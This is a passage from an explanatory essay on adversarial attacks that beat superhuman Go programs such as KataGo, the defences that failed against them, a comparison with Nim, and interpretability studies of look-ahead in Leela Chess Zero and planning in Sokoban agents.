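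The attack changed considerably during training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating the strongest network without search by luring it into building a huge group with few liberties. The adversary surrounded this group with stones that KataGo could capture at any time, and KataGo did not detect that its own group was about to run out of liberties. This still failed almost every time against KataGo with 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly aiming for what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group, a closed ring of connected KataGo stones around some of the adversary's own. The adversary did not learn to build traps deep enough to beat a victim with a lot of search until nearly 500 million steps.

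The final adversary, using 600 visits per move, had these results:

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The patch creates a weakness of its own. When two groups live side by side without eyes, the right move can be to pass, but the patched KataGo isn't allowed to. The cyclic attack doesn't depend on this weakness, because it works just as well against the unpatched program.

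The last two win rates are less certain than the others. A 72% result over 50 games is consistent with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable against an agent searching with ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, and that at 512 it is more than 600 rating points above the best human player. They based this on a chain of games between programs, starting with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. This method assumes that a program that beats a strong player will also beat weaker ones. The adversary is an exception, but there is no sign that KataGo has similar trouble with normal human play.

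The cyclic attack took much more computation to find than the passing attack. Training the adversary used 14% as much computation as training KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because games against a victim that searches heavily take a lot of computation to generate. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half as much computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

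### One game

An expert Go player on the team annotated a game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits.

The adversary plays poor moves from the start. Before the tenth move, KataGo already estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human would agree. At move 20, the adversary starts building a small group as bait in one quarter of the board. Any experienced player would call this group dead. Elsewhere, the adversary stays close to the edges and lets KataGo take the centre.

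KataGo's stones surround the adversary's small group and connect on the far side, forming a ring around it. KataGo appears to have an enormous lead.

From move 74, the adversary builds a second wall outside the ring over more than 100 moves, and KataGo often plays elsewhere, perhaps because it is already so strong in that area. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides, so like any other surrounded group, it has to make two eyes, break out or capture some of the stones around it.

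Until move 189, KataGo can still save the ring with straightforward moves. The annotator thinks even someone who had played for a few months might find them. KataGo doesn't play any of them, and after that it can't recover, though the game goes on for another 109 moves.

In a typical game of this kind, KataGo's value head estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident. KataGo's network greatly overestimates the safety of such rings, probably because of how it counts liberties around a loop.

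The adversary sometimes loses. In all ten losses that the team examined, it had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but did not, partly because its search did not account for KataGo defending. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but it may not have detected the danger, since the moves that saved it were also natural ways to finish a game it was winning easily.

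### Amateurs, other programs and a win by hand

A Go novice who co-wrote the paper played both adversaries and won every game. The passing adversary lost overwhelmingly, and the cyclic adversary lost by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

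KataGo beats players at the level of top professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, which completes the circle the researchers had been looking for. The comparison with amateurs is slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played humans. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped it much, because its tricks work poorly even on some other versions of KataGo.

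They also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other Go programs at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. In a comment on the forum explainer, one of the researchers says that all these wins came from the cyclic attack, and that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players in the world. The novice who had beaten the adversary would have no chance of winning that often against the top-ranked human.

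The low win rates understate how vulnerable the other programs were, because the adversary had learned KataGo's habits and its search kept predicting KataGo's moves even against a different program. A person who understands the attack can adapt it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. On the public server, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was unaffiliated with the team and was the strongest available there at the time.

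Pelrine then gave that bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically any opponent, human or computer. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had to set up his bait in an area that the bot's stones already surrounded. His encirclement had gaps, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones, but it did neither until it was too late. Other people have since used the attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

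The attack is a general strategy that works in different parts of the board and against different programs. Because a human can learn it, it can't depend on reproducing one exact sequence of moves or an invisible pattern of stones. It still takes skill. The forum explainer includes a recipe, with a warning that most readers could not use it, because Pelrine, who did, is an unusually strong amateur. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

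### Unfamiliar positions

The first test is whether an agent stays competent in unfamiliar situations, and here KataGo did not. It played incompetently rather than skilfully pursuing a goal other than winning, because the move that would save its ring of stones would also win the game.

Still, KataGo handles many kinds of strange play and, like the humanoid runner, collapses only against carefully chosen ones. The researchers wrote several simple opponents, including one that plays random legal moves and one that copies KataGo's moves in mirror image. The best of them, which plays randomly around the edge of the board, won 45% of its games against the unpatched network when KataGo played black without search. None of these opponents did well once KataGo used at least four visits, and they rarely beat the patched version even without search.

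A very early version of KataGo was harder for the mature attacks to beat than the strongest version. According to the annotator, this weak network plays many defensive moves when it is far ahead, whether it needs them or not, and some of them happen to save the group. Human beginners do the same. The early network's better results therefore probably don't come from understanding the danger better, and doing well in an unfamiliar situation isn't enough to show that an agent works out consequences.

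The paper also includes a position built by hand to test KataGo. Black has several columns of stones with gaps between them, and can win by connecting them all and capturing a large white group. The method is simple: if White plays into a gap, Black connects there, and otherwise Black connects any two unconnected columns. A human who sees the idea can follow it to the end. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. One mistake anywhere in the long sequence is enough to lose, so a player that judges each move afresh, without a general plan, is at a disadvantage.

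These failures count against a robust planner, but they fit both a planner with patchy judgement and a pure heuristic system.

One objection is that the comparison is unfair to KataGo, because the adversary had a million games to probe an opponent that could not learn from its losses. No human has ever faced anything like that. In the comments on the forum explainer, one person imagines doing the same to a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Another replies that such a search would surely find flaws in Carlsen's play, but none that a generally weak player could exploit. Nobody can run this experiment. The difficulty of finding the attack on KataGo does explain why years of ordinary use had not exposed it, but once Pelrine knew the method, he needed no special access to repeat it.

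### More search

KataGo used ten million visits to the adversary's 600, about 16,700 times as much search, and still lost most of the games. The forum explainer gives the ratio as 1,600, which is too low by a factor of ten. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits. Searching more than that didn't help and may have hurt.

KataGo lost less often as it searched more, but this could be partly because the adversary predicted its moves less accurately. The adversary's search assumed a victim that doesn't search. An older version of the adversary won all its test games when it simulated the victim's search exactly, but did worse when it assumed the victim didn't search. KataGo might also have built fewer rings when it searched more, without judging them any better.

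To get around these problems, Pelrine picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had one last chance to win. KataGo had originally chosen the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000, so looking further ahead does correct some of the mistakes.

These games came from an adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In a sample of 25 games against the lower-search victim, KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. The team then gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it chose a losing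 move in all five.

The search's reliance on the value head helps to explain this. If the value head rates the ring as safe, every line is scored as a win until the ring is almost gone, so the search does not favor the saving move. While all moves score about equally, the search spreads its visits roughly according to the policy head's probabilities. If the policy head gave each move in a capturing sequence a 10% chance, a three-move sequence would get about one visit in a thousand, but an eight-move sequence would get about one in a hundred million. Even when a few visits reach the capture, the search averages their bad results with many good ones.

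KataGo with search therefore behaves much like a planner with patchy judgement. Extra search removed the passing mistake almost at once and corrected many of the shallower ring mistakes, whereas a pure heuristic system would have improved little. The deepest ring mistakes remained even with more search than any player could use in practice. The test is much less informative about the network alone, which lost every game to the cyclic adversary, because the network evaluates each position in a single pass of fixed length and cannot be given more time.

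## Why Go programs misjudge rings of stones, and the defences that failed (2023 to 2025)

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts some of a ring's liberties more than once. He explained the idea in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the forum post explaining the attack. He was more than 70% confident that it described the main reason for the failure, but he had not confirmed it by examining the network's calculations.

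### Counting round a loop

The KataGo networks of that time were convolutional, and each layer updated every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information from further away had to travel one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

A large group can have liberties spread over half the board, so the network needs a way to add them up. Wu thinks training would easily find a method in which each stone passes a running total to the next. For example, a stone that has one liberty of its own and receives a total of 3 from its eastern neighbour passes 4 to its western neighbour, while a second total runs the other way. This method works if the group is a line, or has branches that never meet again, because every total eventually reaches an end and stops.

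A ring might have four liberties, one each on its north, east, south and west sides. A total that starts at 1 in the north rises to 2 in the east, 3 in the south and 4 in the west. Four is the right answer, but the western stones connect to the northern ones, and the total doesn't show that it already includes the northern liberty. The count therefore continues into the north and adds that liberty again, making 5. After a second lap the total is 8.

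The error matters when two groups are trying to capture each other, because the one with fewer liberties usually loses. If a ring has four liberties and the stones surrounding it have six, the ring is likely to be captured. A network that counts the ring's four liberties as eight will rate the ring as safe and play elsewhere.

To avoid the error, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers face the same choice when they write code to explore a set of connected points. Code that doesn't record where it has been is shorter and needs less memory, but while it works on anything shaped like a tree, it goes wrong on loops.

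Training would correct the shortcut only if rings decided games reasonably often. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, but a network needs only a few layers to recognise one as a whole. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. A notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

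### The evidence for double counting

Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the ring no longer closed but the group inside was still surrounded. KataGo did not misjudge the edited positions. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside or shared with the group inside.

The explainer's writer had doubted that the liberty theory fully explained the errors, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because if KataGo handles interior liberties until the surrounding stones form a loop, the loop must cause the trouble.

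His edits are good evidence that the loop matters, but they don't show that the network double-counts, because any shortcut that relied on groups having ends would fail in the same positions. Wu allows for this by applying his 70% to the broader claim that convolution and a shortage of examples together explain the failure, even if the details of the counting are wrong.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute, on two positions that differed by a single stone. Only one of the positions contained a closed ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 they differed strongly in a few channels, which are the separate maps of the board that each layer computes. The researchers then ran the ring position through a later KataGo network that had been trained on such positions. Its activations differed from the original network's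 in much the same way as the original's had changed when the ring was broken.

A large ring should be detectable only deep in a convolutional network, because information has to travel around the ring first. The changed channels are therefore a plausible location for the mistake. The comparison doesn't show what those channels compute, so it can't distinguish double counting from some other error about rings.

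Other Go programs make the same error as KataGo. Wu tried test positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which are also built on AlphaZero's method, and all three badly misjudged rings.

### Starting games from ring positions

To supply examples the network might lack, KataGo's public training run started 0.08% of its self-play games, from December 2022, in positions where the attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Wu reported dramatic changes in the network's predictions within two months, which supports his view that such positions had been too rare before.

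At first the remedy seemed to work. The original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against networks that had received the new training. It went on to win 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer training or other defences would do better. The team, which included several people who had found the original attack, wanted a program that would not make blunders a human could easily avoid, and that no opponent trained with little compute could reliably beat.

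The researchers first attacked a KataGo network from December 2023, which had trained on rings for a year. A new ring attack won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training in February 2024. The researchers then trained another adversary against a network from May 2024, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. In total, training this adversary took 9% as much computation as training the network.

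The new attack lures KataGo into a larger, more oblong ring than before. If the extra training had taught the network to count properly, it would be able to count for a ring of any size or shape. The network seems instead to have learned to handle rings that resembled its training examples.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that didn't use rings. They took a version of the original adversary from before it had discovered rings and trained it against the December 2023 network. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. The researchers estimated that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

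The attack relies on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". KataGo adds a second stone to one of its own that is already in danger, and the adversary captures both. The rule against repetition then stops KataGo from capturing one stone back, because that would restore the board to how it looked before KataGo added its stone. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

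KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing by offering the stones. A human would connect them instead.

Double counting around a loop can't explain this mistake. A more general explanation that could cover both attacks is that the rule against repetition rarely changes which move is best, so a network can nearly always ignore it. Search detects the gift much more easily than it detects a ring, and the gift attack is much less effective when KataGo uses more visits.

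### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had added examples by hand after people found new attacks. Tseng and colleagues instead ran nine rounds of training, starting with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so it saw far more ring attacks than the official program did.

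One commenter on the forum explainer had predicted that such a contest could cycle through the four corners of the board forever. A network that lost to rings in the top left corner might learn to avoid them there, then lose to rings in the top right. While learning to avoid those, it might forget how to avoid rings in the top left.

With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones. The researchers think it could still beat the earlier ones because its training data included games from every previous round. But this training did not prepare it for the next adversary.

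The final adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All the adversaries in the series used rings, but they differed in the ring's size and position, and especially in the shape of the small group inside it. The final adversary tended to use a tiny group. People find these differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another.

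After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a new adversary against the final KataGo, again starting from the early version that had not learned about rings. It still learned a ring attack, this time with a long ring and many stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used for the whole defence. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not seem to help.

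An attacker with a modest budget could beat a superhuman version of the program, but not one that searched a lot. The original adversary had not stalled in this way, so the defence did make the later part of the attack harder, but the better-trained final adversary still succeeded.

The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended version the researchers started with won 66% of games against the final defended version when both used 4,096 visits.

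### A Go program without convolutions

Wu's explanation gives convolution a large role because it forces information to travel from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. A transformer layer can combine information from distant parts of the board directly, so it doesn't have to pass a total around the ring one stone at a time.

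The team trained the transformer from scratch on games against itself. It was weaker than a convolutional program given the same amount of computation, but it won two of three games against professionals. On their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers rate it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

The transformer still lost to rings. An adversary trained further against it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% when the transformer used 512 visits. That is more than such a weak player could expect from ordinary play, as were its few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

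Convolution therefore can't be a necessary cause. Wu had written that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. His account of convolutional networks might still be correct, and the transformer might make a similar mistake for another reason. A version of his account could also apply to both, since it may be easier for a network to learn to count without keeping track of what it has already counted, however it moves information around.

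The test was limited because the transformer had only 16 layers and was trained with about a fortieth of the computation used for the June 2022 KataGo. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They also cite another group's network, which mixes convolution with a transformer. It was more robust on a set of ring positions than a similar convolutional network, but still vulnerable. Architecture may therefore affect how severe the weakness is without causing it.

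### The causes that remain

Convolution can't be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as another likely one. In self-play, both sides are copies of the same network, so they share the same strengths and blind spots. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy defending the ring won't rescue it, but the other copy won't attack it either, so the mistake can survive training. A weaker opponent with different habits might have exposed it early.

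This is partly why examples are scarce. Games between copies of a program contain the positions those copies tend to reach, which rarely include large vulnerable rings. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation. During the nine rounds, KataGo faced ring attacks in a large share of its games and still lost to slightly different rings, so the variety of examples must matter as well as the number.

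A third possibility is that the weakness comes from deep learning in general. Perhaps networks tend to learn many local rules that fit the training positions instead of one rule that covers all of them, regardless of architecture or opponent. Tseng and colleagues leave this open. Training a strong network by a different method could help show whether deep learning or self-play is the cause. They mention methods that train against a population of strategies, and the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, but they did not try either on Go.

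### How much the defences helped

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
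| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure in the table looks odd because the transformer had so little training, while its attacker's computation includes everything used to train the original adversary. The additional training against the transformer took less computation than training the transformer did.

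Training against examples protected well against any attack that didn't change. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust by training against enough attacks, and that faster ways of finding attacks would therefore help the defence.

The defences also lowered the adversaries' win rates when KataGo searched heavily. The June 2022 KataGo lost 72% of its games to the original adversary even with ten million visits, whereas none of the later ring attacks won more than 56% of games against a defended KataGo at 65,536 visits. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the adversaries had different amounts of training, but both the gift attack and the fresh ring attack became much weaker as KataGo searched more.

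None of the defences stopped the programs from making blunders that a human would avoid. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can choose the right moves against these attacks almost every time. Against most of the rings, the player only has to capture the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot escape, before the adversary captures the ring. Pelrine, the expert who had beaten the undefended programs, could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

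### A game with an exact rule

Nobody has a formula for which groups are safe in Go, so it is hard to say precisely what KataGo's network failed to learn. Nim is a much simpler game. It starts with several piles of counters, and players take turns choosing a pile and removing one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

To apply the winning rule, a player writes the size of each pile in binary and adds each column without carrying, so that an even number of 1s gives 0 and an odd number gives 1. If the result, called the nim-sum, is 0, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making it 0.

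With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the calculation is:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 010, or 2. To make it 0, the player has to change only the twos digit of one pile. Changing 3 (011) gives 1 (001), so the winning move takes two counters from the pile of 3. The same change would turn 4 into 6 and 5 into 7, and players can't add counters. Any move the opponent then makes changes at least one digit of one pile, which makes the nim-sum nonzero again.

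In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. Their network was an LSTM, which reads its input in sequence, rather than a convolutional network or a transformer. They tried games of five, six and seven piles, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on.

After 500 rounds of training, the network's value head correctly identified about 90% of five-pile positions as winning or losing. With six piles it was right a little over 60% of the time, and with seven it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The policy head's choices were also almost random with seven piles. Yet the seven-pile program kept getting better against older versions of itself for about 420 rounds, so it was learning something that helped it beat them without learning the rule.

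Zhou and Riis describe this as the difference between a champion and an expert. A champion can win from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering the game towards familiar situations. An expert finds the best move in any position that legal play can reach. By this definition, KataGo is a champion but not an expert.

Search didn't always correct the network's mistakes. In one position with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last pile, but the policy head gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. The search had tried the winning move once after 65,536 visits, and about nine times after more than four million. In a six-pile position where the policy head gave the wrong move a lower probability, the search did find the winning move, which had received 99.1% of the visits by the four-million mark.

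Zhou and Riis report a similar case in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program based on AlphaZero's method. It missed a forced checkmate in five moves during a game against Stockfish, and still had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. They say a traditional chess search would find such a mate almost at once.

### Why Nim is hard for a network

The nim-sum depends on whether each column has an odd or even number of 1s, a property called parity. Parity is hard to approximate because changing a single digit reverses the answer. If you can't see one pile, you may learn almost nothing about who is winning from the others, whereas a Go player who can see most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess.

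In the first of two further experiments on where the problem lies, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-pile network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position, and kept the training procedure the same. The table came to choose moves about twice as accurately as the network, so the games had contained enough information to learn from. But the table was no better than the network at judging who was winning.

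They then changed the rules so that each player owned certain piles and could take counters only from those. Under these rules, the best strategy was to take one counter at a time and outlast the opponent. The same kind of network, with the same settings, learned this within ten rounds. Together, the experiments suggest that the main obstacle, at least for choosing moves, was the network's difficulty with parity, not self-play itself.

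This makes Nim a useful but inexact comparison with Go. Parity decides every game of Nim, whereas rings are rare in ordinary Go games. KataGo's network could learn to judge particular kinds of ring correctly once it had examples, which suggests that the variety of rings was a larger part of its problem.

The Nim program was also far smaller than KataGo and used only 50 to 100 visits per move in training. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. They acknowledge that their network treated the order of the piles as meaningful, although it doesn't affect the best play, and that a more suitable design might learn faster.

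A network that sees the previous position as well as the current one can learn a simpler rule, according to *NIM*, a Queen Mary University of London web page about Riis's later work. Suppose a player has left piles of 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. In binary, only the ones digit has changed, so the player can return the nim-sum to 0 by changing the ones digit of another pile, here by removing the pile of 1. This avoids working out the parity of the whole board, but it works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of 0, so a player facing an arbitrary position still needs the full rule.

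### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. On July 29, 2026, its training site announced the first official release to support them and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On August 25, the developers uploaded the first transformers to the public training run and began switching self-play to them. By mid-September, they thought problems with training were still holding the transformers back. The strongest network with a confident rating on the site is now one of these transformers.

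Those ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they are little help in predicting how the program would do against a weak opponent trained to exploit it. The site's updates don't mention rings. The new networks could be a far better test of the transformer explanation than the small one that Tseng and colleagues trained. But nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of the new networks by early October 2026.

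## Planning found inside trained networks (2024 to 2025)

KataGo's defeats don't settle whether its network plans. Researchers have looked for planning more directly by examining what other networks compute. The clearest cases come from chess and a box-pushing puzzle, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces only heuristics.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one concept, such as where a piece will go next, from a network's activations. A linear probe has a set of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies the activations by each set of weights, adds up the results for each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

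Suppose a network has two activations for a square, 1 and 2, and a probe uses them to predict whether the box on that square will move right or down. If the weights for "right" are 2 and 0, the total is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2. If the weights for "down" are 0 and 2, the total is 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4, which is higher, so the probe predicts "down".

Even a very accurate probe proves little by itself. It might have learned to work out the answer from the position, without the network having done so. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use in its decisions. And some future outputs are easy to predict even if the network isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts in twos (0, 2, 4, 6 and so on).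 A probe could probably read off several of the coming numbers.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change some activations and see whether the network's choice changes as expected. In the example, adding the weights for "right" to the activations changes them from 1 and 2 to 3 and 2, so the totals become 6 for "right" and 4 for "down". If the box then moves right, the network was using those numbers to decide. If it still moves down, the probe had probably found a by-product. Interventions need controls too, because a large enough random change will disrupt almost any network.

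### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with the search switched off. The network picks a move in a single pass through 15 layers, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600. It is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at each one.

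The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the player who makes the first move also makes the third. They threw out every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because heuristics might be enough for those. They also threw out the puzzles that the main network got wrong, because they had no reason to expect the correct line to be inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

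In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the rook move.

To find out which squares mattered, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original position while overwriting one square's activations at one layer with those from the changed position.

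At layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most damaging of the 61 squares with no special role, chosen separately for each puzzle, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

Attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer, provided more detailed evidence. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Deleting that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

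Other heads follow the movements of one type of piece, so a "rook head" links squares that a rook could travel between. In the example, blocking what the rook heads carry away from h4 should remove the network's information about what a rook there would attack. Blocks of this kind lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Recognition of a familiar tactical pattern in which h4 matters could explain some of the patching results, but it explains this one less well, because the rook is not on h4 yet and the network still depends on what the rook would do there.

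Finally, the team trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given where the first one did. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Leela therefore passes the third test, whether representations of future outcomes drive choices, at least in these puzzles. Because the puzzles were selected, we can't estimate from them how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The results were weaker for the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several.

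### Longer lines and specialised parts

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question in the same network. He used 609 puzzles in which the network had two promising lines. Corrupting the squares that belonged to one line often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it were evaluating both.

Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh was hard to read, though easier than in a random network, and he puts the limit of Leela's look-ahead at about that move. Zhou and Riis describe a game against Stockfish in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five, which would end on the ninth move, counting both players' moves.

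Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the type of puzzle. The head that carries information back from the third move matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and play then continues elsewhere. If all three moves land on one square, two other heads matter more, and if they land on three different squares, no single head matters much. Some heads also behave differently when checkmate is near. Leela seems to have learned several specialised ways of looking ahead, since a general search procedure would not need separate parts for captures and checkmates.

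Probes can read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but neither study found that overwriting the activations at a reply's landing square had much direct effect on Leela's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the reply is obvious in most of these positions. Alternatively, the network might check whether its own follow-up works without examining the defence very carefully, which would be a serious weakness in a planner.

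These results also may not carry over to networks trained on outcome reward. Leela's developers trained this network to reproduce the results of an earlier version's tree search, so it had a planner to imitate, like the policy head of an AlphaZero-style program. Its look-ahead shows that a network can encode some of a search in its weights, but does not show that rewards for winning would have produced the same ability.

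### Sokoban and learning from reward

The better evidence on that point comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on Sokoban using the policy gradient with a learned baseline, without giving it a model of the game or a search program. Its network is recurrent, so it keeps activations from one step to the next, and it runs them through three layers three times before every action. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of working memory to help a network search.

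The agent solved 99% of the test levels. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time. The agent did all three, but such behaviour can have other causes. A plain convolutional network with no memory solved 92% of the levels, while one with a structure designed for planning solved only 56%, so a high score is weak evidence of how a network solves the levels.

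How an agent uses extra time is more informative. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and showed it the opening position several times before letting it move. Six of these extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. This improvement came from the network itself, unlike KataGo's gains from longer search.

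The agent had even learned to give itself extra time. It sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, although every step slightly reduced its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circling. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, and these agents replaced much of their circling with waiting.

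### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of an agent of this kind. They required evidence that it forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans affect what it does.

They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either answer can be "never". The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though some arrows are missing or wrong.

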